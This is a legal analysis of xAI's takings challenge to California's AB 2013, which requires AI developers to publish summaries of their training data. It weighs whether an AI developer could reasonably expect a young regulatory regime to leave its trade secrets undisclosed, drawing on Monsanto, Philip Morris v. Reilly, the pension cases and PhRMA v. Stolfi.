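# Whether frontier AI developers can reasonably expect to stay unregulated

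## The dispute over California's training-data law and the legal test behind it

*xAI v. Bonta* is a federal lawsuit over California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013), which requires developers of generative AI (software that produces text, images or other content on request) to publish a summary of the data they trained it on. xAI, Elon Musk's company and the developer of the Grok models, sued Rob Bonta, California's attorney general. xAI says that when it began building its models in early 2023, state and federal law protected information about its training data as a trade secret. It argues that California cannot now make it disclose that information without paying for it. California responds that AB 2013 is an ordinary disclosure rule for a consumer product, and that xAI has not identified any secret it would have to publish.

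Legislatures usually regulate an industry after people have invested in it, and some of those investors will have counted on the old rules, or on there being none. American law protects some of these expectations but not others. The argument for protecting them is very new in frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of their time, which a few well-funded developers build. In its suit over California's training-data law, xAI claims that it had no reason to expect such a law. A critic of the suit replied in January 2026 that when a regulatory regime is just beginning, nobody has grounds to assume that regulation will not follow.

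### What AB 2013 requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 2013 in September 2024, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires a developer that offers a generative AI system to Californians, even free of charge, to post on its website a "high-level summary of the datasets used in the development" of that system. The summary must address at least twelve topics, which The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces from the district court's order. The developer must identify the sources or owners of the datasets and state whether it bought or licensed them and whether they contain material under copyright, trademark or patent. It must also give the number and types of data points and state whether the datasets include personal information or aggregate consumer information. The remaining topics are how the datasets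 serve the system's purpose, whether and why the developer cleaned or processed them, when it collected them, when it first used them, and whether it used synthetic data.

Developers can give the numbers as general ranges, and can use estimates for datasets that keep changing. They do not have to hand over the datasets themselves, and *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the statute does not expressly require a searchable list of individual works either. The duty applies to companies of every size and covers systems released since 1 January 2022. It arises again whenever a developer substantially updates a model, for instance by retraining it. Three kinds of system are exempt: those that serve only security and integrity, those that only operate aircraft in the national airspace, and national security, military or defence systems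 available only to a federal entity.

AB 2013 has no exemption for trade secrets. A year later, California included one in SB 53, its law on safety disclosures by frontier developers, which lets them redact trade secrets from what they publish (Sokhansanj, 2026, *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*). AB 2013 also has no penalty clause of its own. The attorney general would probably enforce it through California's general unfair competition statute, and the state's Justice Department has asked for money from that statute's fund to do so.

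Much of the case depends on the meaning of "high-level", which the law does not define. If a developer can comply by writing that it used public internet data and some licensed material, it is hard to see what secret it loses. If the attorney general can require the name and size of each dataset, xAI's complaint is much stronger. The twelve topics do not settle the question because they are only a minimum, and the attorney general had issued no guidance when Sokhansanj wrote in January 2026.

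### How a secret can count as property

The Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution says that government may not take private property "for public use, without just compensation". The government can seize a field to build a road, for example, but it must pay the owner, so that a few owners do not bear a cost that the public as a whole should bear. The law can also treat a rule as a taking if it burdens property heavily enough, even though the government seizes nothing, and lawyers call this a regulatory taking.

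A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors do not know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide data, that such information can be property under the Takings Clause. This protection is not entirely secure. In *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, Musser (2026) notes that the Court has not taken another case about an alleged taking of a trade secret since *Monsanto*, though it still cites the decision with approval. Musser also notes that patents may not have the same protection.

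Trade secrets are also an unusual kind of property because publication destroys them, whereas a landowner who must let strangers cross a field still has the field. Musser argues that AI developers are unusually exposed to this risk because they have little other intellectual property protection. Copyright requires a human author, and a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) come from a mathematical process without one. Patents cover only inventions specific enough to define in an application. Much of the field's progress comes from better data curation, more computing power and accumulated know-how, and trade-secret law is the only form of intellectual property law that covers those.

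xAI claims secrets in three things: the sources of its datasets, their sizes, and its methods for cleaning them. The reasoning appears in xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). Many developers, it says, might train on legal material from the courts' own websites, while a few also use less obvious sources such as Justia, a free legal database. A rival that learned of the extra source could simply go and get it. As for keeping the information secret, xAI lists confidentiality agreements for all employees, access that depends on role and expires with the project, and simulated security breaches.

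### Two routes to a taking

xAI makes two separate takings arguments, and its expectations matter to only one of them.

xAI leads with the claim that AB 2013 is a *per se* taking, meaning one that counts as a taking without any weighing of circumstances. Musser describes the relevant rule as the "total wipeout" rule, under which a regulation is a taking if it eliminates all economically beneficial use of the property, and regards the other *per se* rules as largely irrelevant to trade secrets. xAI relies on one of those other rules, from *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021). In that case, which concerned union organisers' access to California farms, the Supreme Court treated a regulation that appropriates an owner's right to exclude others as a taking in itself. xAI argues that the right to exclude is the whole of the property in a trade secret. If the courts accept this, California would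 have to pay whether or not xAI could have foreseen the law.

Precedent gives this argument limited support. According to Musser, a court has only once struck down an entire statute for taking trade secrets without compensation. That case, *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), concerned a Massachusetts law that forced tobacco companies to disclose their formulas. The two judges in the majority disagreed on why the law failed. One thought disclosure wiped out all of the trade secrets' value. The other thought the wipeout rule applied only to land, but found that the law failed the more flexible test courts use for regulatory takings.

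That test comes from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. City of New York* (1978), a dispute over building above Grand Central Terminal. Courts look at the rule's economic impact, its interference with reasonable investment-backed expectations, and the character of the government's action. xAI says it wins on all three, but in a footnote to its motion it reserves the right to ask the Supreme Court to overrule *Penn Central*.

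To assess economic impact, courts compare the value a rule removes from the property with the value that remains. The Ninth Circuit (2026), the federal appeals court whose territory includes California, restated this in July in an unrelated property case and noted that it had found no taking in some earlier cases with losses of 75 to 92.5 per cent. So a heavy loss may not be enough. For xAI, much depends on what the court measures. Publication removes nearly all the value of a secret considered alone, but xAI could still train on the underlying dataset. xAI responds that rivals could then copy its models, so it would lose its competitive edge even though it kept the data.

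On expectations, xAI says it began investing about a year before legislators introduced AB 2013, relying on California and federal trade-secret statutes. It also objects that the law reaches back to January 2022. xAI had no models in 2022, so the backward reach affects it only through Grok-1 and Grok-2, which it released before the governor signed the bill. Sokhansanj thinks the backward reach could strengthen a takings claim, since developers of the older models had no transparency duty to plan around. The trade-secret statutes existed when xAI invested, but it is much less clear whether a company could read them as an assurance about future legislation. They let xAI sue a rival for stealing its secrets, which is not obviously a promise that California will never require disclosure.

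The character of the government's action is the vaguest of the three factors, and Musser calls it "often mysterious". Roughly, courts ask how closely the rule resembles an outright seizure. xAI argues that AB 2013 applies across the board, gives developers no way to mark information as confidential, and helps competitors more than consumers, who mostly want to know how well a model performs. California says the summaries help people compare systems and judge where a system's biases or limitations might come from. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit that filed a brief supporting the state, likens the summary to an ingredient label.

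xAI does not ask for money. It wants a declaration that the law is unconstitutional and, as the law firm Goodwin (2026) reports, a permanent injunction against enforcement. That may seem odd under a clause that only requires payment. xAI's reasoning is that California offers no procedure for compensating it, and so may not enforce the law against it at all. There is authority on both sides of this point too: the missing procedure was the reason the whole Massachusetts statute fell in *Philip Morris*, whereas in *Monsanto* the Supreme Court approved a scheme that sent companies to arbitration over the value of their secrets before they could go to court.

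### What the courts have decided

xAI filed its complaint on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. The next day it posted a short disclosure of its own, which it describes as high-level and free of trade secrets. In January 2026 it asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would have stopped California from enforcing the law while the case went on. To get one, a plaintiff must show that it is likely to win.

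Judge Jesus Bernal of the federal district court in central California refused xAI's request on 4 March 2026, though he agreed that xAI could bring the case. According to the trade news site PPC Land (2026), he reasoned that xAI had complied only in part, evidently wished to disclose no more, and faced a state that would not rule out enforcement. But xAI failed at the first step of its takings claim, which was to show that it had a trade secret to lose. Courts in the Ninth Circuit require a plaintiff to describe its secrets specifically enough to distinguish them from general knowledge in the field. xAI mostly described what AI companies do in general. It conceded that many of them use overlapping datasets and argued that the differences matter, but it never alleged that its own datasets were unique, or notably larger or smaller than its competitors', or that its cleaning methods were distinctive.

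Bernal left room for a stronger complaint. *Trade Secrets 2026* (Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, 2026) quotes him as accepting that, "hypothetically, datasets and details about them could be trade secrets", and as finding the claim unlikely to succeed "based on the Complaint as pled". It is hard for a company to describe a secret in order to protect it, but courts have ways of handling this, and xAI's own motion cites protective orders that shield AI training data from disclosure in other lawsuits. xAI could presumably have given the court more detail than it did.

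The takings analysis seems to have ended there. Neither PPC Land nor Nathan and colleagues report any *Penn Central* analysis in the order, and the judge did not need one, because without an identified secret there was no property whose loss he could weigh. So it appears that no court has yet ruled on whether an AI developer could reasonably expect its training data to stay free of a disclosure rule.

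xAI's competitors have meanwhile made its position harder. OpenAI and Anthropic both posted summaries without suing. OpenAI's, as Popular AI describes it, groups the data for all its systems into broad sources such as public material, data from partnerships, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, and gives roughly 2018 as the start of collection. If California treats summaries like that as sufficient, Sokhansanj argues, xAI would have to show why its own compliance would cost it something that its rivals' did not cost them. This is a strong point, but it depends on that "if". A thin summary that nobody has challenged is not proof that the state will accept it, and xAI says there is a material risk that California will find its own limited disclosure insufficient.

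xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit on 17 March 2026, in case No. 26-1591, and the district judge paused his own proceedings to wait for the result. The takings claim is still in the appeal, but much of the argument concerns free speech. xAI says the law unconstitutionally compels it to speak, and this was the claim on which Bernal saw a "distinct possibility" that it would eventually prevail. (He also rejected, on the early record, an argument that the law is too vague.) The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes a supporting brief for California on the First Amendment question, and Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology confined its brief to the same ground.

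The appeals court heard oral argument on 18 November 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends, a question close to xAI's worry about the term "high-level", which runs through its whole case. Popular AI reports that by 28 November the court had published no decision and the duty to disclose remained in force. The judges could rule for California on takings by agreeing that xAI has not identified a secret, or they could rule for xAI on speech alone. Either way, they would not have to decide what xAI was entitled to expect in 2023.

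## The argument that a young regulatory regime gives no ground to expect freedom from rules

Both sides have argued about what xAI was entitled to expect in 2023, even if the Ninth Circuit never decides the question. Other developers could make xAI's argument against other AI laws, and other legislatures could give the same reply.

xAI's case is mostly a matter of dates. In its motion of 16 January 2026, xAI says it began developing its own models in March and April 2023 and put substantial time and money into acquiring datasets. It gave Grok-1 a limited public release that November. Legislators introduced AB 2013 in January 2024. Throughout this period, California and federal statutes protected trade secrets, and xAI says it expected them to cover its dataset information. It had no notice that a state might make it publish that information, and no reason to expect to lose the secrets' value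 "months after releasing its first AI model".

xAI also appeals to history. States have protected trade secrets for as long as companies have been innovating, it says, and companies relied on that protection when they developed fertilisers, aircraft parts and soft drinks. It sees no reason to treat AI differently. A state might answer that it makes property law and can change it, and xAI has two Supreme Court cases ready for that. It cites *Murr v. Wisconsin* (2017) for the point that states do not have unlimited authority to define property rights and expectations. In *Tyler v. Hennepin County* (2023), a county sold a home over unpaid tax and kept the surplus. The Court held that a government cannot avoid paying for property by refusing to recognise an interest that it recognises everywhere else.

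The dates help xAI less than it suggests. The bill was introduced only nine or ten months after xAI was founded, so any later spending on data happened while the bill was public. xAI released Grok-3 and Grok-4 in 2025, after the governor had signed the bill. A signed statute is strong notice of regulation, unlike a pending bill, since many bills fail. xAI treats all its dataset information as if one expectation from early 2023 covered it, but its claim really concerns what it developed in 2023, and a court might ask how much of that is still valuable.

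### Hattingh's reply

The reply comes from Hattingh (2026), in *xAI’s Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI. Hattingh accepts part of xAI's position: a state cannot capriciously revoke property that it has recognised and that companies have relied on, at least without compensation. The disagreement is about whether xAI had good grounds for relying on anything here. The argument takes up only a few sentences, and it is easier to examine in numbered steps:

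1. American law has always balanced the protection of commercial secrets against the public's interest in being informed. States have regulated commerce to serve that interest for as long as they have protected secrets.
2. High-level summaries of AI training data are a new form of information in a new industry, so there is no long tradition of protecting them from regulation.
3. When xAI invested in its information and developed it, the regulatory regime was in its infancy.
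4. It was therefore unreasonable for xAI to assume that regulation would not follow.
5. The regulators' response time was reasonable.

To support the first step, Hattingh lists California laws that make companies disclose the chemicals in cleaning products, cookware, menstrual products and pesticides, and laws that make digital services disclose their privacy policies and automatic renewal practices. These laws show that California often makes sellers tell the public about their products, but they are weaker evidence that it makes them reveal secrets. A privacy policy is not secret, and a list of chemicals may or may not give away a formula. A developer who knew all these laws in 2023 could still have thought that disclosure rules usually do not require companies to reveal their most valuable information.

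The fifth step addresses the worry that investors may start to read a legislature's inaction as acceptance if an industry grows for decades without regulation. Hattingh does not say how long is too long, but a bill that arrived within a year of xAI's start gave xAI little time to form that impression.

California has made a similar argument in court. MLex's *California opposes xAI's injunction against AI data disclosure law* (2026) reports that the state told the judge on 2 February that AB 2013 does not require companies to disclose trade secrets. xAI's *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026), filed in a drug-pricing case at the Supreme Court, quotes California's fallback argument that xAI "should have expected" closer attention from regulators, even though generative AI was new. California is making a bolder claim than Hattingh, who says only that xAI should not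 have assumed there would be no regulation, because it is claiming that more scrutiny was probable.

### Likely, possible or foreseeable

Someone who says that xAI should have seen regulation coming could mean any of three things:

- Regulation was likely. A well-informed developer in 2023 would have thought AI legislation more probable than not.
- Nobody could rule regulation out. A developer had no good reason to treat a future without rules as settled.
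- This particular rule was foreseeable. A developer could have anticipated a law that made it publish facts about its training data, with no exemption for trade secrets, even for models it had already released.

A developer can expect regulation without expecting a particular rule. Suppose a developer in April 2023 put the chance that California would regulate AI within three years at 70 per cent, and the chance that it would make developers publish information about their training data at 10 per cent. (The numbers are invented.) This developer thought regulation likely and a training-data law unlikely, but could not rule out either.

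Hattingh concludes that "it would not have been reasonable then to assume regulation would not follow". The youth of the regime is a good reason to think that nobody could rule regulation out. When a new industry has no rule on some subject, legislators have probably not got to it yet, whereas in an old industry they may have considered a rule and decided against it. So xAI could infer very little about what California would do next from the absence of AI rules in early 2023.

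The regime's youth gave xAI very little reason to expect either rules or continued freedom from them. To show that rules were likely, California would need facts from the time, such as the bills that legislators elsewhere were considering or what Elon Musk was saying about AI regulation. The regime's youth gave even less reason to expect a specific rule with twelve required topics and a start date in 2022.

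At one point Hattingh asks whether the regulations "were foreseeable" or whether xAI had a reasonable expectation that they would not come, as though these were one question. But a company can fail to foresee a rule without having any reason to expect that it won't come. Most people are in that position about most future laws, because they have never thought about them.

Because xAI is the one claiming an expectation, Hattingh only has to show that the expectation had no good basis, not that regulation was likely. The fourth step would be a complete answer if xAI had expected that nobody would regulate it. But xAI says it expected something narrower, which is that California would not make it publish its secrets without paying for them. It could have expected this while also expecting plenty of regulation, such as safety testing or liability for harmful outputs. California later showed that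 regulation is compatible with protecting secrets when it passed SB 53, which regulates frontier developers but lets them redact trade secrets.

Hattingh therefore needs to show that xAI could not rule out a rule of roughly this kind, not just regulation in general, and the infancy of AI regulation alone does not establish that. The California product laws come closer. If a state makes manufacturers list the chemicals in cookware, a company selling software to its consumers has some reason to think it might one day have to disclose what went into the software. The youth of the industry then explains why the state had not yet required this. If this is right, the list of ordinary disclosure laws is the most useful part of Hattingh's argument, and the infancy of AI regulation is secondary.

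The fact that xAI could not rule out a disclosure requirement does not show that it was unreasonable to rely on there being none. The developer in the example thought there was a 90 per cent chance that it would never have to publish anything about its training data, which is a reasonable expectation in the everyday sense. Denying that expectation legal protection requires a further principle that investors bear the risks they can foresee, even fairly small ones. That principle may be sensible, since investors can take such risks into account when they decide how much to spend. But it is a view about who should bear a loss, and it does not follow from what xAI could predict. It also needs some limit, because no investor can ever completely rule out a change in the law.

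### How to describe what xAI expected

The second step in Hattingh's argument depends on how one describes the information. The expectation that the law would protect xAI's "trade secrets" is old and well supported, while the expectation that it would protect xAI's "high-level summaries of AI training data" is new and has no support, yet both descriptions are accurate. Lawyers call this the level-of-generality problem. It can arise in any argument from tradition, because almost anything can count as traditional or new depending on how broadly it is described.

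Each side also describes the protected information and the regulation at different levels of generality. Hattingh describes the information narrowly and finds no tradition of protecting it, then describes the regulation broadly, as states informing the public about commerce, and finds a long tradition. In equally narrow terms, there was no tradition of making anyone publish AI training-data summaries either. xAI does the opposite, describing its property broadly, as trade secrets, and the regulation narrowly, as a sweeping duty, of which it had no notice, to disclose this confidential information. If both sides used broad descriptions throughout, they would find two old traditions to balance against each other, and if they used narrow ones, they would find none. Either way, xAI would have no obvious entitlement, and California would have no obvious answer to its claim.

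The way trade-secret law classifies information seems to support xAI's broad description. The law covers whatever is secret and valuable because it is secret, rather than a list of subjects, and Hattingh agrees that in principle this can include virtually any information that meets the criteria. A company with a new kind of secret does not have to wait for a tradition of protecting such secrets. If it did, the most innovative companies would have the least protection, which would be strange for a body of law usually justified as encouraging innovation. Courts seem to have had no trouble fitting AI training data into the existing category. xAI cites a September 2024 protective order in *Tremblay v. OpenAI* and a July 2025 decision in *Andersen v. Stability AI*, in which the court thought that making a developer disclose its training data "raises serious competitive concerns". xAI cannot have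 relied on either of these in 2023, but they suggest that its broad description was a natural one.

However, trade secret statutes are aimed at rivals who steal, and a protective order at an opponent in a lawsuit. Neither is directed at a legislature that wants the public to know something. xAI had excellent grounds to expect protection from theft, and AB 2013 does not make theft legal, although publishing a secret ends the secrecy that the law protects. It had much weaker grounds to expect protection from disclosure laws, as would a company outside AI, such as a paint manufacturer. xAI's best answer is to cite *Tyler* and argue that if California recognises the property when a rival takes it, California should also recognise it when the state does. But the county in *Tyler* kept money that belonged to the homeowner, while California would keep nothing. The parties disagree about whether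 forced publication is a taking at all.

The word "summary" also makes Hattingh's narrow description more persuasive than it should be, because it suggests that xAI would lose nothing valuable. That may be true. In Hattingh's example, a developer could disclose that it filters its data without revealing its new filtering technique. But if the summaries reveal no secrets, xAI loses its case for that reason, whatever it expected. Judge Bernal ruled on similar grounds in March, when he found that xAI had not identified a secret. xAI's expectations matter only if the disclosure would reveal something secret and valuable, and in that case "high-level summary" is a poor description of what xAI would lose.

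A fairer description, somewhere in between, is that xAI expected California not to make it publish valuable secrets about how it makes a consumer product. Whether that expectation was reasonable depends on how far California had gone in requiring similar disclosures for other products, and hardly at all on how new AI is. The evidence about those other products is mixed.

### Whether the argument proves too much

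Every new industry begins without rules written for it. If the newness of a regulatory regime is enough to defeat an investor's expectations, it seems that nobody who invests early in a new industry can have any, even though early investors often take the greatest risks. In its Supreme Court brief, xAI says that if California's version of the argument "were really the law, then no trade secret is safe".

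xAI can point to a recent ruling about the opposite kind of industry. Oregon passed a law in 2018 that requires drug manufacturers to report on certain prices and explain their price increases. A state agency must publish the reports, including any trade secrets in them, unless it decides that the public interest does not require it. PhRMA, the drug manufacturers' trade association, sued, and a district judge held that the state would take the manufacturers' property each time it published a secret on public-interest grounds. In the Ninth Circuit's *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), a three-judge panel reversed that decision. As PhRMA's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) describes the ruling, manufacturers have no reasonable investment-backed expectation of secrecy because they choose to operate in a "highly regulated" industry. PhRMA objects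 that this has no logical limit and would apply equally to companies in healthcare, energy and finance.

Under the Oregon ruling, a company in an old, heavily regulated industry should have expected a new rule because it already faced so many. Under the infancy argument, the lack of rules in a new industry is itself a reason to expect them. If both are accepted, it is hard to see how any company could reasonably expect to avoid new rules.

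PhRMA and xAI both want the Supreme Court to overturn the ruling, so they may be overstating its breadth. Part of the Appeal's *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You* points out that PhRMA brought a facial challenge, which attacks a law as a whole instead of one application of it. The court therefore had to consider whether every disclosure of a secret under the Oregon law would upset reasonable expectations, and PhRMA could lose even if some disclosures would. xAI brings its takings claim only on its own behalf, which is easier than a facial challenge. xAI also did not enter a highly regulated industry in 2023, so California has to extend the ruling's reasoning to use it here. The ruling also may not survive. *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law* (Moreno, 2026) reports that the Supreme Court asked the federal government on 22 June whether it should hear PhRMA's case.

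In any case, the infancy argument concerns only the expectation that there will be no regulation, so Hattingh does not have to accept that early investors have no protected expectations. Investors can also expect the state not to confiscate their property and to keep its promises, however old the industry is. A developer in April 2023 had no grounds for assuming that California would never require safety tests or product labels, but it had very good grounds for assuming that the state would not seize its computers and give them to a state university. If California had collected the developer's data under a written assurance of confidentiality, the developer could also have expected the state not to publish it. The Supreme Court relied on an assurance of this kind when it protected some of the pesticide secrets in *Monsanto*.

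Hattingh also thinks that trade-secret claims are strongest once legal expectations are well established, and that for now legislators can still shape those expectations. On this view, a mature AI industry could have expectations about secrecy that xAI did not have in 2023. This position is much narrower than the one xAI attacks.

This answers the general objection, but it does not settle xAI's own case, because xAI says that AB 2013 is a confiscation. If a secret is property and publication destroys it, the infancy argument is irrelevant. If AB 2013 is more like an ingredient label, the argument works, though California hardly needs it. How much the argument supports also depends on what "high-level" means, which AB 2013 does not define. Developers in a young regime might have reason to expect a duty to publish a page of general categories, but hardly a duty to name every dataset.

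Hattingh offers California another way to present the law as ordinary regulation, by treating disclosure as a condition of operating in the California market. A developer that values its secrets more than its Californian customers can stay out. PhRMA attacks this kind of reasoning in the Oregon case, citing *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), in which the Supreme Court said that selling lawful products is not a "special governmental benefit" that the government can withhold until the seller gives up a constitutional right. Even if California can overcome *Horne*, a developer can only make this choice about models it has not yet released.

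### Models released before the law

AB 2013 also covers models released before the law existed. Hattingh concedes that the market-condition argument is "considerably weaker" for these models, since their developers cannot now opt out. Sokhansanj writes that a takings claim over a trade secret depends on whether the owner could reasonably expect confidentiality under the laws that applied when it developed the information, so the retroactive part of AB 2013 could help xAI. Loring (2026), in *When Courts Become the Regulator*, agrees that retroactivity makes the expectation of confidentiality harder to rebut.

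The infancy argument is also weaker for models a developer has already trained and released. A developer who thinks rules may come can prepare, for instance by choosing data sources it would not mind naming, but it can no longer make that choice for a released model. Even if xAI had no grounds to assume that California would leave AI unregulated, it does not follow that xAI should have expected California to ask about Grok-1.

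It is less clear how much this matters to xAI in practice. Its claimed secrets are about datasets, and developers presumably use a good dataset more than once. If xAI trained Grok-4 on a source it had already used for Grok-1, it would have to disclose that source even under a law that did not cover the older model. The retroactive part adds to what xAI must disclose only where it used a source or method for its early models and then dropped it, and those are unlikely to be its most valuable secrets. A developer that left the California market before 2024 would have a better complaint, because it never had the chance to decide whether selling there was worth the disclosure.

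## What makes an expectation reasonable in American law

American courts have no general definition of a reasonable investment-backed expectation. The Supreme Court said in *Monsanto* that it must be more than a "unilateral expectation or an abstract need", so a company's sincere belief that it would keep its secrets is not enough without support from outside the company. In the leading cases, courts have looked for a government promise or a long practice of leaving the information alone, and have treated a record of regulation as a reason to expect more. In early 2023 xAI had no promise, its industry was too young for a long practice, and California had hardly regulated the industry, so each case fits xAI only in part.

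### A government promise

*Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) arose under a federal law that required manufacturers to register a pesticide before selling it across state lines, and to support the application with health, safety and environmental data. Monsanto had spent more than $23 million on such data. In 1978 Congress allowed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to disclose the data to the public and to rely on one company's data when it considered a rival's application, and Monsanto sued.

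Congress had already changed the disclosure rules once, in 1972, so the Court sorted the data by the date on which Monsanto submitted it:

| Date of submission | Rule on disclosure at that date | Could disclosure be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before the 1972 amendments | None | No |
| Between the 1972 and 1978 amendments | The EPA could not disclose data that the company had marked as a trade secret | Yes |
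| After the 1978 amendments | The EPA could disclose health, safety and environmental data, even if it was a trade secret | No |

Only the middle period could support a taking, because that was the only time Monsanto submitted data under an explicit guarantee of confidentiality. A government that obtains a secret by promising to keep it must compensate the owner if it later publishes the secret.

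For the earliest data, Monsanto pointed to the federal Trade Secrets Act, which makes it a crime for federal employees to reveal business secrets without legal authority. The Court replied that the Act was not a guarantee to companies that submit data, and that "absent an express promise" Monsanto had no reasonable expectation of secrecy. It added that because the public had long worried about pesticides and the government had long regulated them, there was a substantial possibility that the government would favour disclosure once it considered the question.

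The Court did not say whether either reason would have been enough alone. If the lack of a promise is enough, xAI loses, because California never promised to keep the company's dataset information confidential. If a history of regulation is also necessary, xAI can argue that AI had none in 2023.

Either way, the ruling weakens xAI's claim that it relied on trade-secret statutes. The Trade Secrets Act restrained government officials, yet the Court did not treat it as a promise. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, one of the statutes xAI cites, does not even restrain states, because it expressly exempts any otherwise lawful activity by a state government.

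Monsanto lost on the latest data for a different reason. After 1978 it knew that the EPA could disclose what it submitted, and it submitted the data anyway in return for the right to sell pesticides in the United States. The Court regarded this as a voluntary exchange, as long as the conditions were rationally related to a legitimate government interest. Monsanto could have kept its data secret by selling only abroad.

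Monsanto's protection depended on when it submitted the data, not on when it did the research. Data from an old experiment would have had no protection if Monsanto had first sent it to the EPA in 1979. If courts treat AB 2013 the same way, xAI's expectations in early 2023 hardly matter, because it would be publishing its summaries under a law it already knew about. But the submission date makes sense as a test only if the company can still refuse to submit. Monsanto could withhold its data and give up the registration, whereas xAI has no such choice about Grok-1 and Grok-2.

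#### What Monsanto won

The Supreme Court vacated a district court judgment that had declared parts of the pesticide statute unconstitutional and forbidden the EPA to use them. It held that the EPA's disclosure or use of the data from the middle period might be a taking of Monsanto's property, and that any such taking would be for a public use. Because Monsanto could then sue the United States for compensation in the Claims Court, under a general statute that allows such suits, it could not have an injunction beforehand. Commentators often describe this result loosely, and *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (Hattingh, 2025) wrongly says that the Court "struck down a part of a law".

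Companies had to go through arbitration first, where a rival that benefited from a company's data had to pay for it. The company could then sue the government only for any shortfall. The Court declined to rule on Monsanto's constitutional objections to this scheme because no arbitration had yet taken place. Monsanto therefore had a possible claim for money but no award, and the EPA kept its power to disclose the data.

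If xAI won on the same terms, it would have to publish its summaries and then seek compensation from California. xAI wants much more than that, which is why it argues that California has no procedure for paying.

### Long practice without a promise

*Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002) is the best precedent for a company that was never promised anything. A Massachusetts law required tobacco companies to report the ingredients of each brand, and let the state publish them where this "could reduce risks to public health". No one had guaranteed the companies secrecy, but they had kept their recipes secret for decades, and legislators knew it. Since 1984 federal law had required cigarette manufacturers to report their ingredients, but in a form that hid which company used which ingredient. Hattingh reads the decision by the First Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Massachusetts, as resting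 on a legal tradition of letting tobacco companies keep this information secret.

That is a fair description of Judge Juan Torruella's opinion, which applied the *Penn Central* test and found that the companies could reasonably expect to keep their recipes secret. He also thought the state's justification was weak. In a passage that xAI quotes, he wrote that a state that destroys valuable trade secrets should have to show "more than a possible beneficial effect".

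Judge Bruce Selya cast the second vote, but he relied on the total wipeout rule, which does not require asking what the companies expected. A majority therefore agreed on the result but not on any view about expectations. When xAI cites the decision to show that a company can have a protected expectation without a promise, xAI is relying on one judge from a court whose decisions do not bind the Ninth Circuit.

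The First Circuit has also been less generous to companies since. In 2005 it upheld a Maine law that made pharmacy benefit managers, which run prescription coverage for health insurers, disclose their conflicts of interest and financial arrangements to their clients. The Ninth Circuit later noted that the controlling opinion held that these companies should have expected they might have to make such disclosures, because the state and federal governments regulate healthcare so heavily. Maine did not make the disclosures public, though, so the companies lost less than the tobacco companies would have.

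Legislators had also long known that cigarette recipes were secret, and had regulated other aspects of tobacco without publishing them. The tobacco companies could take this as some evidence that legislators had decided to leave the recipes alone. xAI could not draw the same inference, because it had been building models for less than a year when a California legislator introduced AB 2013. To show a long practice, xAI has to appeal to the protection of trade secrets in general, but Torruella had much more evidence than that.

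### A record of regulation

Two pension cases show how existing regulation can defeat an expectation. In many industries, several employers pay into one pension plan for their workers. Congress began to regulate these plans closely in 1974. In 1980 it required employers that left an underfunded plan to pay a share of the pensions the plan could not cover.

In *Connolly v. Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation* (1986), the trustees of a construction workers' pension plan argued that making employers pay to leave the plan was a taking, because their agreement limited each employer's obligation to its regular contributions. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. Congress had been concerned with pension plans for decades, and under the 1974 statute a departing employer might already have to pay if the plan collapsed within five years. A prudent employer therefore had notice that leaving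 could become more expensive. Employers also could not use a contract to exempt themselves from regulation by Congress.

*Concrete Pipe v. Construction Laborers Pension Trust* (1993) was a harder case, because the employer could point to a statutory cap. Concrete Pipe had contributed to a plan for only about three years in the late 1970s, and the plan billed it for roughly $268,000 when it left. The 1974 statute had capped this kind of liability at 30 per cent of an employer's net worth, and Concrete Pipe said its bill was 46 per cent of its shareholders' equity. It still lost, because the Court saw no reasonable basis for expecting that Congress would never lift the cap.

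In both *Monsanto* and the pension case, a company relied on the words of a federal statute that Congress later changed, yet only Monsanto had a protected expectation. The best explanation is that the EPA obtained Monsanto's data under a guarantee, whereas the pension cap was just the current rule. Companies may plan around a current rule, but they cannot treat it as a commitment about future rules. California's trade-secret statute looks more like the cap, since California obtained nothing from xAI in return.

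xAI has two good replies. Neither employer owned a specific thing that Congress took, since they simply owed more money than before, while a trade secret is property that publication destroys. And both companies worked in a field where Congress already had a scheme and was strengthening it. AB 2013 did not amend an earlier law about training data, because California had none. The state could describe the field more broadly, as consumer products or the handling of personal data, and then xAI did enter a regulated one. But almost every business sells something or holds personal data, so on this description nearly everyone would have notice of nearly every disclosure law.

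The principle has limits even in a regulated field. The Supreme Court found one in *Eastern Enterprises v. Apfel* (1998), a case about a law that applied very far back in time.

### The precedent that binds the judges in xAI's case

The judges hearing xAI's appeal have to follow *PhRMA v. Stolfi*, the Ninth Circuit's 2025 decision on Oregon's drug-pricing law, unless the Supreme Court or a larger panel of their own court overrules it. By December 2023, drug manufacturers had claimed more than 10,500 trade secrets in their reports to Oregon. The state agency had published none of them, so PhRMA was challenging publications that had not yet happened.

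Judge Lucy Koh, who wrote the opinion, began with a presumption that applies regardless of industry. Quoting *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), she wrote that an owner of personal property, as opposed to land, "ought to be aware of the possibility" that new regulation will make the property worthless. This presumption helps California more than anything else in the opinion because it covers a company that nobody has regulated before.

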